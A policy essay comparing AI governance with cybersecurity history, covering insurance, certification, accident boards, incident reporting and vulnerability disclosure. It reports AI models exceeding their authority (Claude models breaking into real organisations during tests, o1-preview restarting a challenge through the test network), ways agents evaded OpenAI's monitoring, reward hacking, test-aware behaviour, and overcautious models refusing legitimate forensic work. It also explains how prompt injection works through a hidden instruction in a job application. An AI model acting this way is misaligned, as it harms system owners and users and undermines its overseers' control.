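Trout adds that even a crude premium gives a company a reason to deploy less AI if the premium rises with the scale of deployment. That is true, but companies deploying at the same scale would pay the same premium however careful they were, so it would give them no reason to improve their safeguards.

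Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes his strongest example from nuclear power. He reports that by the 1970s American insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved roughly right, while a government report had put it at one in 20,000. For AI catastrophes he proposes a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own jointly and that would inspect its members. He concedes that this is unlikely to happen unless governments require companies to carry such insurance.

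The nuclear case had preconditions that AI lacks. A 1957 law limited the industry's liability, operators had to carry insurance, and federal inspectors also checked the same plants. Reactors also changed slowly. A mutual for AI might have only a handful of members, and a single catastrophe could cost more than they could jointly pay. Trout and his critics still agree that insurers need mandatory incident reports. They could settle part of their dispute by checking whether insurers quote a lower premium to the safer of two AI companies of the same size.

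### Government testing of secure computers

Reliable certificates might have made it easier for insurers to assess customers. The US government had been trying to certify computers since the 1970s. In *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, traces the effort to the arrival of time-sharing in the 1960s, when several people began to use one machine at once and defence agencies worried that users would see each other's secrets. He judges that standards and testing have been "at best a partial success".

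The fullest test of the idea was the Orange Book, a set of criteria that the NSA's computer security centre published in 1983. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts its history, having reviewed the criteria himself. Government evaluators put each product in a class:

- D, for products with minimal protection.
- C1 and C2, for systems that let users decide who could read their files.
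- B1, B2 and B3, for systems that also enforced secrecy labels, so that a user could not pass a secret file to someone without clearance.
- A1, for systems whose design had also passed a formal mathematical check.

Officials expected companies to reach class C2 quickly and then move up because customers would want the added protection, but few did. Of 76 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, only 15 were in class B2 or above, and several of those covered new versions of the same product. Commercial customers did not want secrecy labels, and the government bought few of the most secure systems. Digital Equipment cancelled its most secure system in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave its own to a consulting company.

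The criteria also proved harder to apply than their designers had expected. An early draft named an IBM product as a likely candidate for C2, but evaluators put it in C1. Evaluators and companies argued about which parts of a system were "security relevant", which one evaluator defined as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Companies hired people to write design documents that satisfied evaluators but were not used to build the product.

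An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book around 1999 and at first worked in much the same way. By then independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones. He credits the Orange Book with encouraging companies to add basic controls, though he is unsure whether they would have done so anyway.

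Testing works well for a toaster because the toaster stays the same after it leaves the laboratory and nobody is looking for faults that the laboratory missed. Software companies change their products constantly, and attackers look for faults that testing missed. Both difficulties apply to AI models, which developers update often and people try to misuse. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports another warning from Baker, that early choices in a testing scheme reflect the time they were made and are hard to undo. The Orange Book's emphasis on secrecy suited military mainframes, but it was still shaping evaluations when most computers were on office desks.

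### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Government employees and contractors carried out the Orange Book evaluations. Murdoch points out in *How Certification Systems Fail* that under later schemes, companies choose the laboratory that tests their product. A laboratory may therefore lose customers if it gains a reputation for failing products.

The payment-card industry has the same arrangement. Card companies require merchants and payment processors to meet a common security standard, and the larger of these businesses hire an approved assessor to confirm that they do. According to eWeek's *Security Experts*, one participant in an online discussion thought half of merchants just wanted a passing grade as cheaply as possible. The security specialist Jeremiah Grossman complained that assessors faced no consequences if hackers later broke into the systems of a merchant they had approved.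 The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later hackers began stealing the details of 40 million cards from it. The assessor may not have been careless, since a network can become insecure after an inspection. The card industry later supervised assessors more closely.

Companies may also want a certificate because it can bring legal protection. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) discusses an Ohio law that gives businesses a defence in some lawsuits over data breaches if they have adopted suitable controls, such as those in a federal framework.

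The best evidence on paid assessors comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists ran in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, remeasured some of the results and later gave bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment combined these changes, it does not show which mattered most. But pollution auditing and AI evaluation have the same conflict of interest, and the remedy does not depend on how the technology works.

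### The test incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which had begun in one of OpenAI's internal tests. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

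The tests were supposed to run without internet access. Ivezic (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests, left the connection open, and that neither company noticed. The models had been told they were in a simulation.

Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, six days before publication. The earliest dated from April, so at least 85 days passed before Anthropic noticed them. The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed them either. A legal deadline for reporting would have affected only the last six days, because it would run from discovery. Ivezic therefore wants constant monitoring of tests as well as deadlines.

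Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed a fourth incident, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in September. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Anthropic also revised its explanation, and noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that the September account contradicted the one from July. In the later assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

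Ivezic blames an arrangement in which developers test their own models or choose and pay someone else to do it. The record of payment-card assessors partly supports that concern, but the arrangement does not explain these incidents, which began with poor isolation and monitoring. An evaluator with no ties to Anthropic could have made the same mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude model deliberately given internet access also took unauthorised actions online. An independent evaluator is more likely to report bad results, but it still needs technical skill and money to prevent accidents.

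### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained much better access that autumn. Anthropic signed an agreement for the nonprofit METR to investigate the incidents independently, with access to staff and to records from before and after them. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, comparing them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The company said it could require narrow redactions in METR's reports but could not veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

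One result suggests such access is useful. METR reported in October that two researchers, one of its own and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that the system did not cover reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has since extended it. An outsider with only the finished model could not have found these gaps.

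But companies can still decide whom to admit and for how long, whereas a bank cannot send its examiner away. Illinois has moved towards compulsion with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the value of these audits will depend largely on who chooses the auditors, who pays them, and whether anyone checks their work.

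### An accident board for computers

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, it can compel witnesses to testify, and lawyers may not use its reports in lawsuits for damages. After the SolarWinds hack, many security specialists wanted an "NTSB for cyber". President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and it began work the next year.

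The new board had few of the NTSB's strengths. Its members were officials and company executives with other full-time jobs, and it could not compel anyone to cooperate. Biden ordered it to begin with SolarWinds, but it never published a review of that attack. Its first report, in July 2022, covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, and its second, a year later, a loose group of young hackers called Lapsus$.

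The third report, in April 2024, came closest to the aviation model. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also revealed that Microsoft had published a theory of how the key was stolen, and had taken months to correct it after realising there was no evidence for it. The next month Microsoft said it would tie part of its executives' pay to security.

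In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. A president would need a new law to abolish the NTSB, which exists by act of Congress, but the review board was created only by executive order. In less than three years, the board showed that outside investigators could learn more than a company had disclosed, but it completed too few cases to show whether its advice prevented later attacks.

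No comparable board investigates AI accidents. Microsoft and Anthropic both had to correct their first explanations, which is an argument for creating such a board. Investigators would also need tools that can analyse evidence of an attack. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July break-in with leading commercial AI models, the models refused because the evidence looked like material for an attack. Ivezic reports that the company instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and examined about 17,600 of the intruder's actions within hours.

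### Ten years without a duty to report

Investigators can only study accidents they hear about. In 2002 California passed the first American law that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and every other state eventually followed. Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues estimated in 2011 that such laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average. The laws also produced the data that insurers used to build the first successful cyber policies.

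These laws did not cover most other attacks, and for years the government hoped that insurers would fill the gap. The Department of Homeland Security held four workshops on insurance between 2012 and 2014, which produced a proposal for an anonymous database of incidents. In December 2020, CISA's web page *Cybersecurity Insurance* still described discussions about how such a database might work. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, almost ten years after the first workshop.

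Even then, the duty did not take effect immediately, because CISA first had to write detailed rules. It proposed them in April 2024 and later postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026, more than four years after the act. Listed companies have had a separate duty to inform investors since late 2023.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not relied on the private sector to collect the data. The harm caused by the delay is hard to estimate. Seven years of reports might have alerted insurers to ransomware before the losses of 2019 and shown which defences failed most often. But attackers' methods would still have changed, and someone would have had to analyse the reports.

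AI legislation has moved faster. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, just over three years after the release of ChatGPT. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers, a trade publication.

| Law or rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California breach law, 2002 | Theft of personal data, to the people affected | No fixed number of days in the original law |
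| Federal act on critical infrastructure, 2022 | Serious cyber incidents and ransom payments, to CISA | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments |
| Federal rule for listed companies, 2023 | Cyber incidents that matter to investors | Four business days after the company decides that an incident matters |
| California SB 53 | Critical AI safety incidents, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
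| New York RAISE Act | Critical AI safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours |

California's law still does not cover harmless losses of control, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Aviation regulators learn a lot from events in which nobody was hurt. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI would collect reports of incidents like those of July 2026 and give companies less reason to hide them.

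### The practice that lasted

Publishing security flaws was controversial long before computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two of Britain's most trusted locks in London, and the public argued about whether he was helping burglars. His defenders replied that burglars already knew such tricks and honest people deserved to know them too. Software researchers later made the same argument. In May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, told the US Senate that any one of them could make the internet unusable in about half an hour. Companies wanted to decide when to reveal flaws in their products, and some threatened researchers with lawsuits.

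Coordinated vulnerability disclosure emerged as the compromise. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which they will publish it. The deadline gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason to do it promptly. Ashish Arora and three colleagues found in 2010 that once a flaw was public, the probability that its maker would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Google's Project Zero, which enforces a 90-day deadline, reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

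The practice has lasted because both sides benefit and it needs no inspectors. Governments later supported it. In 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to publish instructions for reporting flaws, and in 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute people for security research done in good faith. AI is now straining the system. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI.

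In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI. It would include a standard reporting form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre that passes each report to every developer it may concern. The centre matters because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

Some preconditions are weaker for AI. Anyone can buy a program and study it at home, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can close a researcher's account, so the legal protection would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits. Developers also cannot always patch a model. More training may make a harmful answer less likely without ruling it out, and nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model. Under a fixed 90-day deadline, researchers could therefore publish a dangerous method that still works. They could instead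 publish on schedule that a flaw exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has responded, and keep the method private until the developer has dealt with the flaw.

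## How far AI resembles cybersecurity

People hope to reuse several security practices for AI, including coordinated disclosure, and some treat the whole field of cybersecurity as a model. Using cybersecurity as a model for frontier AI is an analogy, so it has to pass the same four tests as the Pearl Harbor and fire insurance analogies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* argues that nuclear history can be useful without being a close match for AI. The same is true of cybersecurity, but a forecast needs more support than a loose analogy provides.

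### What people infer from cybersecurity

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls for an "AI resilience ecosystem" like the one that grew up around the internet, with encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams. In OpenAI's account, these reduced the risk to a level society could live with, although no single policy or company protected the internet. The company wanted governments to encourage something similar for AI through industrial policy, and asked for minimal new regulation of almost all uses of the models of the time. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* makes much the same case using fire and electricity, citing hydrants, building codes and insulated wires, so the recommendation does not depend on anything specific to computers.

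Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, and the technology writer Afua Bruce give regulation more of the credit in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (2025), arguing that rules made security engineers more inventive. Their main example is zero trust, a design that checks every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. They say that federal guidance and purchasing rules encouraged it. But they also credit cloud computing, remote work and attackers, and the idea was about ten years old when the US standards institute published its guidance in 2020. Government criteria can also fail to create a market, as happened with the Orange Book.

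*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety problems with cases from security, internet routing and space software. Developers usually add safety training after a model has learned nearly everything else, much as engineers added security to an internet not designed for it. The internet's routing system relies on each network to announce honestly which addresses it can reach, so a dishonest network can divert other people's traffic. Williams-King and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences, and that developers will have trouble keeping control of models and specifying what to reward.

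Several security specialists think AI is repeating their field's mistakes. In *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*, Marin Ivezic puts AI safety roughly where cybersecurity was in 2001. CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes a decades-old habit of skipping the analysis, building in an assumption and defending it long after the evidence has turned against it. The CERIAS article also calls AI agents new in kind, because they can change and delete files inside a network without a person's approval.

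### How a comparison reaches policy

Potter (2025), in *Naming is framing*, traces some of these mistakes to language. Security staff often call users the "weakest link", which puts more blame on the employee who clicked on a bad attachment than on whoever built a system that one click could break. Potter argues that the AI terms "hallucination", "black box" and "alignment" are similarly misleading because they obscure human responsibility and inflate expectations.

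*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 comparisons for AI, from brains to electricity, and describes how this influence might work. A comparison can affect what engineers and investors build, who studies the technology, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies officials consider, and how legislators and judges classify the technology. For example, the military's idea of cyberspace as a domain helped bring about US Cyber Command.

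The effect of an analogy is easiest to see in court. If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, a 1996 US law may protect its maker from liability for what it writes, but the maker may be liable if they treat the chatbot as a creator of new content. Maas suggests asking four questions about a metaphor rather than looking for the one correct metaphor: which features it emphasises, which it hides, what other metaphors were available and what each would mean for regulation.

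Evidence that words alone change policy is weaker. Maas notes that in the 2011 experiment on crime metaphors, most readers favoured law and order even when the text called crime a virus. In February 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, explaining that long ones could leave it "confused". *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that this wording treats a statistical system as a disoriented person, which leads to the wrong tests of success. But the paper concedes that the limit also made sense when the system was described statistically, so the word apparently did not change the remedy. Names probably matter most once they are in a statute, where a court has to apply them.

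### Scoring the comparison

The forecasts about technical events have held up so far. In July 2026, eighteen months after Williams-King and colleagues made their predictions, the security engineer Eric Rescorla wrote in a draft on AI policy that nobody yet knew how to eliminate the risk of attackers manipulating a model (ekr, 2026). The prediction about control has held up too. In 2024 OpenAI had given its o1-preview model a hacking challenge whose software failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found the service that managed the software, and used it to start the challenge itself. The break-in at Hugging Face two years later also began with a hacking test, but this time the models reached the internet.

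Malware often behaves harmlessly when it detects a researcher's test machine, and Williams-King and colleagues warned that a model might likewise behave well in tests and badly afterwards. In the incidents that Anthropic later disclosed, however, models broke into real systems after its developers had told them they were in a simulation, so a model can also be dangerous when it treats the real world as a test.

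Whether the borrowed measure worked depends on the period examined. In January 2003 the investment bank where Jason Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week because of a worm called SQL Slammer. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. Security improved after companies and officials put pressure on Microsoft, which stopped work on new Windows features for two months to retrain 8,500 employees. OpenAI is right that people came to trust the internet enough to build their lives on it. But the defences it admires came after years of heavy losses, and people may also have tolerated the remaining risk because they had no alternative.

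That history depended on time to learn and a shortage of skilled attackers. Komaitis (2026), in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, argues that much of the internet still relies on attacks being costly and requiring expertise, and that AI is removing both limits. Healey reports that the time between a flaw's announcement and its first known use by attackers has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take an average of 243 days to install a patch. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, AI's cyber capabilities double every five months, which means they would triple in those 243 days. Cyber history may therefore be a poor reference class for AI, for the same reason that the base-rate calculation gave such different answers.

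The comparison also draws attention to attackers and away from the harm a product does in ordinary use. Stewart Gloster and Bruce mention opaque systems that influence hiring, housing and health care. Komaitis argues that governments have often exaggerated security risks to justify more control over data and networks. He accepts that the new risks are real but fears that governments will respond by isolating their networks and AI systems from one another, which would leave poorer countries as easy targets from which attacks could spread.

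### Five errors and their causes

The cyber record contains five recurring errors:

1. Officials prepare for one vivid event and neglect more common harm.
2. They borrow a measure without the condition that made it work elsewhere.
3. They write a legal category that catches the wrong things.
4. They wait for a borrowed mechanism to work and collect no data in the meantime.
5. The people who choose an analogy are often those who benefit from it.

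Vivid events dominated cyber policy because catastrophic attacks were imaginary and the usual harm, theft, was hidden or dull. AI policy has the same weakness, although its vivid events are now partly real. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) describe the response to Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House announced a voluntary review of new models in early June 2026, banned worldwide access to Mythos less than two weeks later, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. They call the danger "governance by streetlight", because officials deal with whatever they happen to see. Meanwhile, a less dramatic problem was growing. An article in Lawfare predicts that AI will find more software flaws than developers can fix, rather than cause a single catastrophe.

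Officials borrowed measures without the conditions that made them work because cyber policy was new, they had trained in other fields, and private companies owned the networks. Private companies also own frontier AI, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins find that most federal agencies sorely lack expertise in it. Researchers can make the same mistake. Williams-King and colleagues recommend formal methods, which use mathematics to check that a system meets a specification, and cite NASA as an example of careful engineering. NASA spends about $30 million a year to keep one 400,000-line program to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary code. NASA's engineers can write down what a spacecraft should do, but Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that human intentions, which an AI system would have to respect, are hard to formalise.

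Legal categories were a poor fit for cybersecurity because the same software serves attackers and defenders, and because technology changes faster than the law. Both are also true of AI. Maas calls the result "governance misspecification", in which a legal term no longer matches the danger it was meant to address. In the 1990s, US export rules set fixed thresholds for "high-performance computers" that didn't account for how quickly computing was changing. Limits on the number of operations used to train an AI model now have much the same problem. After the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit.

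Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's preference for rules based on what models can do. Such rules would target the danger more directly, but they require good tests. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), the head of one testing company says that a harder cyber test would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 100 flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million. The basic terms are also unsettled. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or protecting a country from the effects of AI.

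Data on cyberattacks was scarce for reasons that only partly apply to AI. Attacks had millions of separate victims, many with good reasons to keep quiet, and the government hoped that insurers would gather the figures. By contrast, a handful of AI companies already keep records of what their models do, and several states have passed reporting laws. Companies still have to search those records properly, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that, after the ban on Mythos, a company that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model may hesitate to tell the government unless it has to.

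Self-interested analogies spread in cyber policy because the evidence was secret and the public relied on agencies and contractors that wanted money. AI developers have a similar advantage because they know the most about their models. Ivezic reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the first. Nvidia's chief executive cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that defenders need open-weight models, which customers often run on Nvidia's chips. Security consultants such as Ivezic also gain if governments treat AI as a security problem. *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* identifies a related tactic, "glosslighting", in which people benefit from a word's familiar associations but retreat to a narrow technical definition when someone objects.

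A company's interests do not determine whether a comparison is right, or even what the company will ask for. Ten months after recommending minimal regulation for most AI, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few companies at the frontier, including itself. It also endorsed some California bills it had previously declined to support, and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

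### Differences that cut both ways

AI's clearest advantage over cybersecurity is its small number of developers. A regulator can visit each of them, whereas Charney's plan had to reach the owners of millions of infected computers. But this concentration also gives the companies a great deal of power. Healey expects AI defences to protect mainly the richest organisations and the customers of large AI companies. Most countries would have to rely on American or Chinese firms, and hospital equipment and home routers would often get no protection.

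Inspectors can also count chips, which they could not do with malware. This helps only while the chips are accessible. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that if the United States runs short of computing power in a crisis, exports made months or years earlier will have determined its supply.

Harm without an attacker changes which policies can work. A threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident, and when a model breaks into a system to get a better test score, there is no government behind it to punish. The developer, however, is usually a known company within reach of the law, unlike a ransomware gang in Russia. Lehane proposes that developers monitor their models for such behaviour and promptly notify any organisation whose systems a model has broken into. At first, though, the victim sees only the intrusion and not its source, and Komaitis expects automation to make attribution harder.

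Testing before release has no real equivalent in cyber policy, where defenders seldom see an attacker's tool before someone uses it. Anthropic gave organisations such as Mozilla early access to Mythos, and they found and fixed flaws in their own software first. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tests also carry risks, as the July incidents showed, and a review before release comes too late if a company is already using a dangerous model internally.

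Rapid progress mostly favours whoever adapts faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' success rate on hacking challenges rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. Defenders can use the same models, but finding a flaw takes much less work than fixing it on every machine. If an institution took ten years to mature, as breach reporting did, its rules would be designed for models many generations old.

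Public concern about AI is wider than concern about hacking was, and the Vatican has warned of a "shadow of evil". This concern could give legislators a reason to act before a disaster, whereas pipeline regulators lacked such a reason until Colonial Pipeline shut down. It could also produce bad rules. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that exaggerated fears have led to misguided policy before. The reversals over Mythos in June suggest that a worried government with few prepared options may resort to a ban.

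### When a flaw cannot be patched

Software companies have long released products with flaws and fixed the flaws later. People who bring this habit to AI may assume that every flaw can be patched. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, explains why it is dangerous to equate the two kinds of attack, although the comparison is one of the most natural between AI and cybersecurity.

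SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website might look up a customer by inserting a visitor's text into an SQL command. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, a poorly written site runs it, and the visitor may be able to copy the whole database. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. Attacks of this kind peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

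Prompt injection looks similar, but a language model has no separate channel for instructions. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in white text telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the application as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so it may follow the hidden instruction. Developers can train the model to give priority to the recruiter, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

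Williams-King and colleagues list strict separation of instructions from data among the solutions that AI developers could borrow from cybersecurity. David C doubts that anyone can build it into current models, and his explanation of how those models work is persuasive. A future design might allow it, as Williams-King and colleagues hope when they call for safer architectures, but a company releasing a product today cannot count on that.

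The practical difference is large. If a safeguard blocks a share b of attempts and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − bⁿ

A proper patch blocks every attempt (b = 1), so the number of attempts does not matter. A safeguard that blocks 99 percent of attempts leaves an attacker with a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 500. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. A company that watches for failed attempts may also catch the attacker early, which is one reason David C recommends detailed logs.

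David C's main advice is to limit the damage in advance. A model that reads email from strangers should have no more access than a stranger would, and if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may need to do the job without a language model. This reasoning comes from the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority, so cybersecurity supplied a better comparison as well as the misleading one. He also uses the history of SQL injection as a forecast. Websites adopted databases long before most of them had dealt with the flaw, and a decade of breaches followed. He fears a similar wave as companies add AI to most of their software.

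The developer cannot update open weights that people have already downloaded, and attackers can remove the safeguards from their copies. An update also cannot fix a weakness that lies outside computers. Writing about the publication of AI research, Maas argues that disclosure has usually favoured defenders in software because they could patch, but that the social weaknesses AI can exploit may be far harder, or impossible, to patch.

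Bruce Schneier still recommends a turn to defence. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he considers attempts at control futile. But defences take longer to build in some fields than in others. A few weeks' warning may have been enough for software companies to prepare for Mythos. Defences against a biological weapon include vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, surveillance for new pathogens and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that governments have to start on these before a model can help someone make such a weapon.
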